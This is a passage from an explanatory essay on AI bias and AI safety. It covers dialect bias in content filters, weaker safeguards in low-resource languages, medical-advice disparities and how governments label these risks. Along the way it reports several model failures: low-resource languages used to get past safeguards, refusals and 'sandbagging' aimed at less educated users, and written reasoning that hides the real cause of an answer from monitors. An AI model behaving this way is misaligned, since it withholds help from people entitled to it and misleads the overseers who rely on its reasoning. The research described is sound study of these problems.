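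Engineers can reply that analysts can move the boundary. Leveson's idea of system safety includes laws, management and politics, so an analyst could add insurers and regulators to the diagram. But a larger diagram may be harder to act on, because more of the people in it work for other organizations. Engineers can also reply that a narrow fix is often worth making. Changing what the cost software predicted made its scores much less biased, although the causes of unequal care remained.

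Another weakness is that affected people often have no part in the analysis. One researcher Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that a major difficulty in assessing risks was who was in the room. In the sepsis study, Rismani and colleagues listed parents as stakeholders but left them out of the hospital diagram to keep it simple. They relied on published articles and two experts who had helped build the software.

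The engineers say anyone can take part in hazard analysis. Rismani and colleagues recommend working with communities to list the losses and having analysts with different backgrounds compare their results. The artists in the image study contributed this way, but the researchers still did the analysis. Raji and Dobbe go further than consultation and want affected communities to have a meaningful way to dissent. For example, a parent who attends a workshop can add a hazard to the list but may have no power to delay the product.

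Hazard analysis can also make it seem inevitable that someone will build the system. Rismani and colleagues concede that neither FMEA nor STPA can determine whether a technology is good for society. Their example is software that guesses people's gender from their appearance. An engineer could make it slightly safer, but that would not address the objection to machines guessing anyone's gender at all.

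Engineers reply that they sometimes recommend against building a system, since the surest way to control a hazard is to remove it. Dobbe argues that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be to avoid general-purpose AI and use something simpler. Such advice works when a system is too dangerous, but gender-guessing software could pass a conventional safety analysis and still be unwelcome. Analysts could add privacy or justice to the list of losses, as Rismani and colleagues allow, but a company that has already decided to sell the product has little reason to add a loss that would stop the sale.

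## Do language model safeguards protect all users equally?

Companies add safeguards to language models to protect people, but safeguards can have performance gaps too. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that check text and block whatever looks harmful. Developers also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests and to direct people in crisis to a helpline. Any of these safeguards can block something harmless or let something harmful through, and either mistake may happen more often to some users than to others.

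Researchers usually study wrongful blocking as a fairness problem and missed harm as a problem of coverage or robustness, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). They argue that both mistakes have one cause, which is that filters judge how a message looks and not what its sender is trying to do. (Two of the three work for a company that makes safety software.)

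### Filters that mistake a dialect for abuse

Some words that sound insulting in other varieties of English are ordinary in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Researchers who collect examples of abuse to train a filter often search for words that abusive people use. One widely used collection of 24,783 tweets began with 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and paid workers labelled 77% of the tweets offensive and 6% hate speech. This kind of search can also pick up tweets in which speakers of the dialect use the terms harmlessly, and workers who don't know the dialect may label those tweets offensive. A filter trained on those labels then treats the words themselves as evidence of abuse.

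In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) took a collection of tweets that workers had labeled and estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". They then trained a classifier on the labels. Among tweets that the workers had not labeled offensive, the classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users.

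But the classifier's accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. The workers had labeled so many of the dialect's tweets offensive that the classifier usually matched their labels by flagging nearly all of them. Anyone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served the dialect's speakers better.

Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that was already in public use, had a similar problem. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

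One weakness of the study is that the same words could both mark a tweet as African American English and trigger the classifier. Sap and colleagues therefore also looked at tweets from people who had reported their own race. Black users' tweets were 1.5 times as likely as white users' to get the "offensive" label, compared with about twice as likely when they estimated dialect from words.

Another experiment tested whether better instructions would help. Workers judged 1,351 tweets, and they rated those in African American English as potentially offensive to somebody 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect. So part of the problem came from the labelling, although three-quarters of the workers were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

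In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Thomas Davidson and two colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all five, as Sabadin and colleagues recount. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A filter trained on their labels would be more likely to remove Black users' posts and to miss abuse aimed at them.

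Recent filters still wrongly flag harmless requests more often in some dialects than in others. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite thousands of image requests in five English dialects. An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It flagged fewer in Jamaican English than in standard American English.

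NSFW-T also caught more of the harmful requests in African American English, 88.1% compared with 71.6% in standard English. Auditors would conclude that it treated the dialect's speakers badly if they measured false alarms, but that it worked best on their dialect if they measured missed harm. OpenAI's moderation tool caught fewer of the harmful requests in African American English, 26.9% compared with 30.0% in standard English.

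Kim and colleagues checked whether any unusual spelling would cause the same errors. They added enough typing mistakes to standard English to change a text model's representation of it as much as dialect did, and the filters still reacted differently to dialect. When they trained a filter with NSFW-T's design on equal numbers of examples from each variety, the gap disappeared. Most of the benefit came from balancing the examples rather than from group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the worst-served group. But speakers of these dialects did not write the requests, so the error rates may differ in ordinary use.

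### Safeguards in other languages

In late 2023, researchers found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on 79% of harmful requests in languages with little training data, and on under 1% in English. Those requests were deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, but ordinary users may also get less protection. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in such languages even when nobody was seeking it.

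More recent tests have found smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 harmful requests in English and to 35 of the 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The note attributes the improvement since 2023 to two more years of safety training in many languages. That explanation is doubtful because Meta released this model in July 2024, and it is a different model from GPT-4. The results are also too close to rank the five languages, which each produced between five and eight unsafe answers.

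*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test run by government institutes from several countries and the European Union. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, requests in ten languages and had people judge the answers. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language was within about 10% to 15% of English. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to override a model's instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. English did worst on privacy, about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% for the other.

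The institutes also had a third language model judge the answers. Its judgments differed from those of the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of the English ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. A company that relied on such a judge could therefore miss more safeguard failures in Japanese than in English.

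*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models refused harmless requests, and others let harmful content through. The agreement figure may make the models look worse than they are. If it counts only prompts on which the judgements agree in all 12 languages, a model that judged correctly 84% of the time in each language, with independent errors, would score about 12%. Still, the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds fairly consistent evidence that safeguards weaken as training data gets scarcer.

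Refusals are a smaller problem for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused no medical questions in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. These figures don't measure accuracy, and a confident wrong answer could harm a patient more than a refusal.

The clearest evidence of harm to real people comes from social media. An assessment that Facebook commissioned found that, before 2018, the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that during the war in northern Ethiopia, the moderation systems of Facebook's owner, Meta, failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans, while its algorithms spread them. These cases involved the company as a whole, not only its filters, but they show how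 serious the harm can be when moderation works badly in a language.

### Medical and crisis advice

A chatbot can directly injure someone with bad advice, such as telling a seriously ill patient to stay at home. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way patients write affects such advice. They took Reddit posts asking for medical help and cancer cases with patient summaries written by GPT-4, then changed details that should not affect the advice. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added typing errors or extra spaces, or made the language more anxious or dramatic. Four models then decided whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician or get something like a test.

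Dramatic language had the largest effect, adding 5.9 percentage points to the share of patients whom the models wrongly advised to manage at home, compared with 1.8 points for typing errors. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice about self-management changed 7% to 9% of the time in the study, and not every change meant less care. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, however, reports that range as an increase in advice to self-manage.

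In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the same group (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ten physicians. GPT-4o answered 91.7% of the original cases correctly and the physicians 90.5%. Rewriting the cases in dramatic language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points. Rewriting might have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers separately analyzed the cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after. On these cases, rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8.

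In the later study, most models erred mainly by recommending too much care. Unnecessary appointments are usually less dangerous than missed emergencies, though they waste money and clinicians' time. The later study used different models and more varied cases than the earlier one, so the change does not show that developers corrected one error and caused the other.

A patient's identity can also change a model's medical advice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's identity. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. They also directed Black and homeless patients towards urgent care or invasive procedures more often. An unnecessary procedure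 can injure a healthy person, so more treatment isn't always better. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that one of the Chinese models it tested suggested that women needed less pain medication.

A safeguard can be unsafe even if it treats all groups equally, and sometimes the average failure is much more serious than any difference between groups. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health service in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 medical scenarios and varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care, producing 960 conversations, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. They found no significant effect of race or gender, although the study was too small to rule out medically important differences. But the service missed some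 emergencies. Medical Brief quotes their finding that crisis messages appeared more often when a suicidal patient described no specific method than when the patient did, even though doctors consider a specific method a sign of more immediate danger.

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested crisis support by adding a sentence disclosing the writer's identity, such as gay, Muslim or white, to social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. Six models recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources at fairly similar rates across identities. However, several models more often blamed the writer's distress on discrimination or stigma when the writer belonged to a marginalised group, even if the post gave no such reason. A safety test that counted only helpline referrals would have missed this difference. Such misunderstandings could leave the person's real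 problem unaddressed, but the study did not measure their effect on people.

None of these studies followed real patients who acted on the advice. Some used messages people had written, but the researchers added the identities and many of the changes in style. The errors are a good reason to test a medical chatbot before releasing it, but they can't be used to estimate how many people chatbots have injured.

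### Less educated and less fluent users

A model can also withhold information from one user that it would give to another. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) added short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, refused 3.6% of questions without a biography and almost 11% when the biography described a less educated user who was not a native English speaker. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused far fewer, but all three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for such users.

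Claude refused some questions about anatomy, women's health and drugs when the user was a less educated person from Iran or Russia. In one refusal it wrote, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." The researchers suspect that safety training meant to prevent misinformation caused this unequal treatment by teaching the model to be too cautious with people it classed as less knowledgeable.

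This behaviour had already interested researchers who study misaligned models. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues looked at users' education to investigate whether models tailor their accuracy to the user. They used the term "sandbagging" for a model's tendency to endorse misconceptions when a user seemed less educated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used one of that study's biographies and also examined language, nationality and refusals, but they wanted to find out which users lost access to information.

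The biographies may exaggerate the problem, because a language model wrote most of them and some read like caricatures. Other tests found less of a problem. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model refused no requests for career advice from eight identity groups, though their tone varied. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that a user's poor grammar had little effect on the grammar of the answers, but badly organised prompts tended to get badly organised answers. Someone asking for help with an email would be less likely to notice this than a refusal, but could still get a worse email.

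### What safety researchers learned from bias tests

Safety researchers have also used fairness tests in their own work. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used questions from a test of social bias to check whether a model's written reasoning gives the real reason for its answer. They found that a model could choose an answer that fitted a stereotype and explain it without mentioning the stereotype. Bias tests suit this work because researchers can change a person's group without changing anything else. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the group, the explanation has left out a factor that affected the answer. This also matters for safety because many researchers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by monitoring a model's reasoning, which may look harmless even when the answer is biased.

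Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions by models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simple tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

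They reduced the gap with interpretability, a set of methods that safety researchers use to study what happens inside a model. As a model processes an application, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, x. The researchers used simple invented examples to find a direction, v, along which these numbers differ between groups. They then moved every applicant to the same point along that direction. In simplified form:

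x′ = x − (x · v)v + mv

Here v has a length of 1, x · v is the applicant's original position along v, and m is the middle position that everyone receives. The change usually cut the gap to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%, with little loss of general performance. Making the change requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer could not do this with a commercial model it only rents.

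The method is harder to apply in medicine, where sex can be relevant to a diagnosis. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that three open models stored gender mostly in particular layers, and that altering it in those layers changed predictions such as a patient's risk of depression. Race was more spread out and harder to alter. A developer who removed gender from every prediction might remove both stereotypes and information a doctor needs.

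### When one fix makes another error worse

Silva and Serena Oduro found that studies of filters that harm Black users usually appear as ethics research, even when the filter is a safety measure. This makes it easier for one team to reduce wrongful blocking and another to reduce missed harm without checking each other's results. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested both robustness and bias in models for emergency triage, and found that language models coped better than older methods with missing or unfamiliar data. A study of robustness alone could have ended with that encouraging result and missed any bias.

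Sabadin and colleagues provide good evidence that one of the two errors can rise while the other falls. They tested two sizes of Qwen3Guard, a recent filter for chatbots, on statements that native speakers had written or checked. Some statements were harmless but resembled hate speech, and others were hateful without using slurs or swear words.

| Language | Harmless flagged, small filter | Harmless flagged, large filter | Hateful missed, small filter | Hateful missed, large filter |
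|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3% | 26.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 48.9% | 30.5% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Polish | 43.5% | 31.1% | 42.1% | 18.6% |
| Arabic | 43.4% | 28.7% | 49.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 22.7% | 19.9% | 72.1% | 77.1% |

Replacing the small filter with the large one would reduce both wrongful flags and missed hateful statements in English, Spanish and Polish. In Arabic, it would reduce wrongful flags by about 15 percentage points but increase missed hateful statements by about 14. A company that measured only wrongful flags would report an improvement in every language. The test used the filters outside their normal task of judging requests to chatbots, so the exact rates may not apply to a working product.

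Another filter, PolyGuard, missed 0.7% of the hateful statements in English but 40.0% in Hindi written in Latin script. It missed so few in English partly because it also flagged 60.7% of the harmless statements. A simple list of banned words recognised hardly any Arabic, so it missed every hateful Arabic statement and flagged only 4.3% of the harmless ones, its second-lowest rate.

Developers therefore need to measure both kinds of error in each language, with enough examples to distinguish a real gap from chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 examples per language would still show, on average, a gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. They recommend about 200 examples per language to detect one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, and about 800 for a difference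 of 5 points.

Training a model to avoid openly racist answers can leave less obvious bias in place. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which models gave fairly positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. It also describes a study of reward models, which score answers during training. These models were 4% less accurate on average with text in African American English and tended to give higher scores to white mainstream English. These results don't prove that safety training made the hidden bias worse, but a developer who used such a reward model to make a chatbot more polite could also teach it to avoid the dialect some of its users speak.

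## Who decides what counts as safety, and what follows from the label?

A company that finds its filter blocking harmless posts in one dialect may have to fix it or publish the error rate, or it may have no obligation. Its obligations depend largely on which risks governments and companies have put in writing. Since the start of 2025, Britain, the United States and an international panel of experts have all moved bias out of their main work on AI safety, while the European Union covers both bias and safety in one law.

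### Britain renames its institute

When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

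In the same press release, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected what the team had always focused on. The official remit did narrow, because Sunak had explicitly included bias in it, though Kyle's account may fairly describe how the staff spent their time.

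Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, which helps organisations adopt AI "safely and responsibly". So he still described some work outside the institute as a matter of safety.

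The challenge offered up to £400,000 in grants when it opened in October 2023, while the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million. This isn't a full comparison of spending, because a grant competition doesn't need an institute's budget and other regulators also deal with discrimination. Still, the gap helps explain why critics were not reassured. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing", UKTN (2025) reported.

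Neither severity nor malicious intent fully explains the institute's list of risks. Kyle said it would concentrate on "the most serious risks", but alongside chemical weapons and cyberattacks the list includes fraud, which often hurts people one at a time and can do less damage than a missed cancer. Most of the institute's subjects involve criminals or hostile states. But Kyle also wanted it to study risks from "the models themselves", which need no attacker, while the government left out bias, which usually doesn't need one either.

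A security institute could still have a reason to study some performance gaps because, as Lin and colleagues point out, attackers can exploit a predictable bias. If a chatbot's safeguards are weaker in Swahili than in English, somebody who wants dangerous instructions can ask in Swahili. But an attacker gains nothing when a filter wrongly blocks harmless posts in African American English, so a team that looked only for exploitable weaknesses would overlook that error.

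### Two meanings of bias in Washington

The United States had its own AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for industry. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. The old version encouraged them to help find and fix models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth. In the new one, NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted, and it asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

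In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The following month, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. That framework, published in 2023, lists safety and fairness as separate qualities of a trustworthy system, so NIST could advise companies about bias without calling it a safety problem.

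The framework is voluntary, so deleting a passage doesn't remove a federal legal duty, but it could have legal effects in some states. Texas, for example, offers companies a defence against some claims under its AI law if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. If NIST asks for less work on discrimination, a company may be able to do less and still use that defence.

The word "bias" stayed on the federal agenda, but it now referred to political slant. In September 2025 the renamed centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. A chatbot could pass this test and still give worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect.

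### A chapter that disappeared

The governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 also commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a chapter on bias under the heading "Risks from malfunctions", between chapters on reliability and loss of control. The report defined bias as systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews and often lead to unfair outcomes.

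This definition covers many performance gaps. One of its examples is a model meant to support pregnant women in rural Malawi, which would not work as expected if developers trained it on data from mothers in urban Canada. The chapter also linked bias to release decisions, because imperfect fixes make it hard for policymakers to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. This edition therefore treated bias as one of the things that could make AI unsafe.

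*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has no chapter on bias. It limits its review to "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced capabilities. A footnote explains that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition keeps the chapters on reliability and loss of control, along with others on jobs and human autonomy.

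The team included people who knew about fairness, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the narrower scope. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer, had argued against dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones. Shalaleh Rismani, a core writer, had applied hazard analysis to social harms, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a member of the writing group, had studied the divide between the two fields. The foreword gives two reasons for the scope: careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and other bodies cover the broader concerns.

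One of those bodies, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026), put human rights, information and democracy in one section of its preliminary report, and security, systems and the environment in another. Dividing the work like this is reasonable if governments read both reviews. But a medical chatbot that works badly in Swahili is a reliability problem, which belongs in the first review, and possibly a rights problem, which belongs in the second. Bengio and colleagues don't leave the subject out entirely, since they note that researchers know too little about how well safeguards work for different communities.

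Dobbe complained that the 2025 edition did not explain how its writers chose which risks to include. The 2026 foreword goes a little further and mentions "extensive consultation", but it does not identify who asked for bias to be left out. Leaving bias out has no direct legal effect, because the review makes no policy recommendations. It does have an indirect influence, because officials who use the review as their guide to AI risk will find a chapter on cyberattacks but none on discrimination.

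### What can hold back a model

Some AI companies have written rules for when a new model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. These documents are often called frontier safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. In most of them, the company names a dangerous capability, tests for it during development, and promises extra safeguards or a delay if the model crosses a threshold.

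The usual triggers in company frameworks are help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found that most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, such as a model performing much worse for one racial group. They report two exceptions. At Nvidia, "unlawful discrimination at scale" leads to a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's framework covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. Companies can therefore include discrimination in these frameworks, but a committee review is weaker than a promise not to release the model.

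Severity thresholds can also exclude most performance gaps. OpenAI's April 2025 framework concentrates on severe harm, which it describes as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. However, the harm must come from a single incident. If a chatbot's bad medical advice led to 60 deaths in 60 different homes, it would not meet that condition. The law also limits the causes that count, mostly to weapons, cyberattacks, violent crimes by an AI system and loss of control.

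Developers do test language models for bias, often with a set of questions called BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering). A question might describe an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi with an app, and ask which of them found it difficult. Unless the text gives the answer, the model should reply that it can't tell. On questions like this, the score is:

Bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

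Suppose a model gets 960 of 1,000 such questions right. In the other 40 it picks one of the two people, and 30 of those picks fit the stereotype. Its bias score is 0.04 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no leaning and 1 means it always chooses the stereotype. The score is small because the model rarely guesses, even though three-quarters of its guesses fit the stereotype.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, include results from the BBQ bias test among their broader safety tests. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which help decide what safeguards a model needs, are in separate sections. Neither company set a BBQ score that would stop a release. Bias therefore counts as a safety topic in both reports, but the only set consequence of a bad score is that it gets published, and the developers choose what else to do about it.

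### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
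2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The dangers appear in the first layer, where companies promise to monitor "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to stop their models from hacking systems unintentionally. Discrimination is not on this list, though "areas like" would allow a company to add it, and Nvidia's framework already covers it. But the auditor checks whether the company's controls work as the company intended. If a company has no control for discrimination, an auditor could approve all of its controls without looking for discrimination.

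The accord also creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". The Free Press Journal reported that the accord leaves room for later legislation, which could still require tests for unequal performance.

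Outsiders know little about how the US government reviews advanced models. In a letter dated 9 September and published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. As long as the framework is secret, nobody outside the process can check whether reviewers would raise a concern about a model that failed some groups of users.

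### Europe puts safety and rights in one law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is through product safety law, which applies if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Examples include some medical devices, machines and lifts. The second is through a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. A system on the list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example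 because it does only a narrow preparatory task.

Developers in both groups must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable people. They must examine their data for biases that could endanger people, damage their rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce those biases. The data must also represent the people the system will be used on, closely enough for its purpose. Developers may process sensitive details such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, if they can't detect or correct bias without them.

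A developer therefore doesn't need to decide whether a performance gap is a safety problem or a fairness problem before looking for it. But the distinction does affect who checks the developer's work. An outside body must approve a medical device in the high-risk class, while for most of the listed uses, including hiring, the company assesses itself. The Act sets similar requirements for both kinds of system but relies more often on self-assessment when the main danger is to rights.

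The results can be surprising for four failures that different definitions of safety treat differently:

| Failure | Position under the AI Act | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital software misses patients with dark skin because of an oximeter | Usually high-risk if the software learned from data, but a simple oximeter with a fixed formula is not AI | An outside body, if the software is high-risk |
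| A car's pedestrian detector misses more children | The main duties don't apply directly, but future EU vehicle rules must take them into account | Vehicle approval authorities |
| A hiring screen marks down women | High-risk | Usually the company itself |
| A program writes an insulting caption | Usually not high-risk | Usually nobody |

The Act imposes more direct duties for the hiring screen, which causes no physical injury, than for the pedestrian detector, which could kill a child. The detector is still regulated, because cars need approval under other laws. But any duty to test it separately on children would have to come from vehicle rules, not from the Act's data requirements.

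The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes both safety and fairness problems. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company usually has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. For medical devices, companies report injuries through the existing reporting system and only breaches of rights under the AI Act. If a diagnostic model missed a disease because of a patient's ethnicity, the company might therefore have to report the failure under both systems.

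Discrimination will probably be harder to report than an injury. A hospital can notice that a patient has died, but someone has to compare many decisions on job applications to detect discrimination in hiring. Once authorities find a serious problem, they can order a company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, whether the risk is to health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because technical standards were not ready, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. Under the later dates, companies would not yet have to carry out any of the high-risk duties.

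The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and its definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights. Bengio and colleagues describe the voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply. For the most advanced models, the code covers risk assessment, security and incident reporting. An early draft named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final version requires every company that signs the safety chapter to examine four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider whether their models threaten fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk. Even in Europe, then, the rules for the most advanced models prioritize much the same dangers as the companies' own frameworks.

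### What the safety label can gain

Calling a performance gap a safety problem is most useful when a regulator has the power to act before anyone sues, as American regulators did with airbags and pulse oximeters. A patient who doesn't know an oximeter was wrong won't sue, but the regulator can warn everyone or require better tests. Europe's outside checks on medical devices have a similar advantage over the self-assessment of hiring software.

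The label may also get a problem more attention inside a company. If a release framework covers the problem, engineers have to test for it by a certain date and managers have to respond to the result. At present, calling bias a safety problem would change little at most companies, because a bad score on the BBQ bias benchmark already appears under that heading and triggers no action. Someone would also have to specify how large a gap is too large and what the company must do about it.

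The political benefits of the safety label have changed over time. In 2023, presidents and prime ministers wanted to be associated with "AI safety". By February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance was trying to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios (2026) recalled a year later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Renaming a fairness project "AI safety" would have given it little protection from political attack in Washington that spring. The September 2026 accord suggests that the administration has since become more interested in safety controls, but not that this interest extends to unequal treatment.

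More specific words might work better. A developer could describe worse answers in Swahili as a reliability problem, which the 2026 international review still covers, or weaker safeguards in Swahili as a security flaw. These descriptions would be accurate and might bring money for a fix, but they would help only with the gaps they fit. An accurate and secure hiring tool might still reject disabled applicants for reasons unrelated to the job.

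### What it can lose

Discrimination law often lets people bring claims that safety rules don't. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a hiring screen passes 300 men and 200 women. If it had passed women at the same rate, 100 more would have reached an interview. Nobody can identify those 100 women, and none of them has an injury to report. Under American employment law, these figures could still support a claim of disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer would then have to show that the screen was job-related and necessary for the business.

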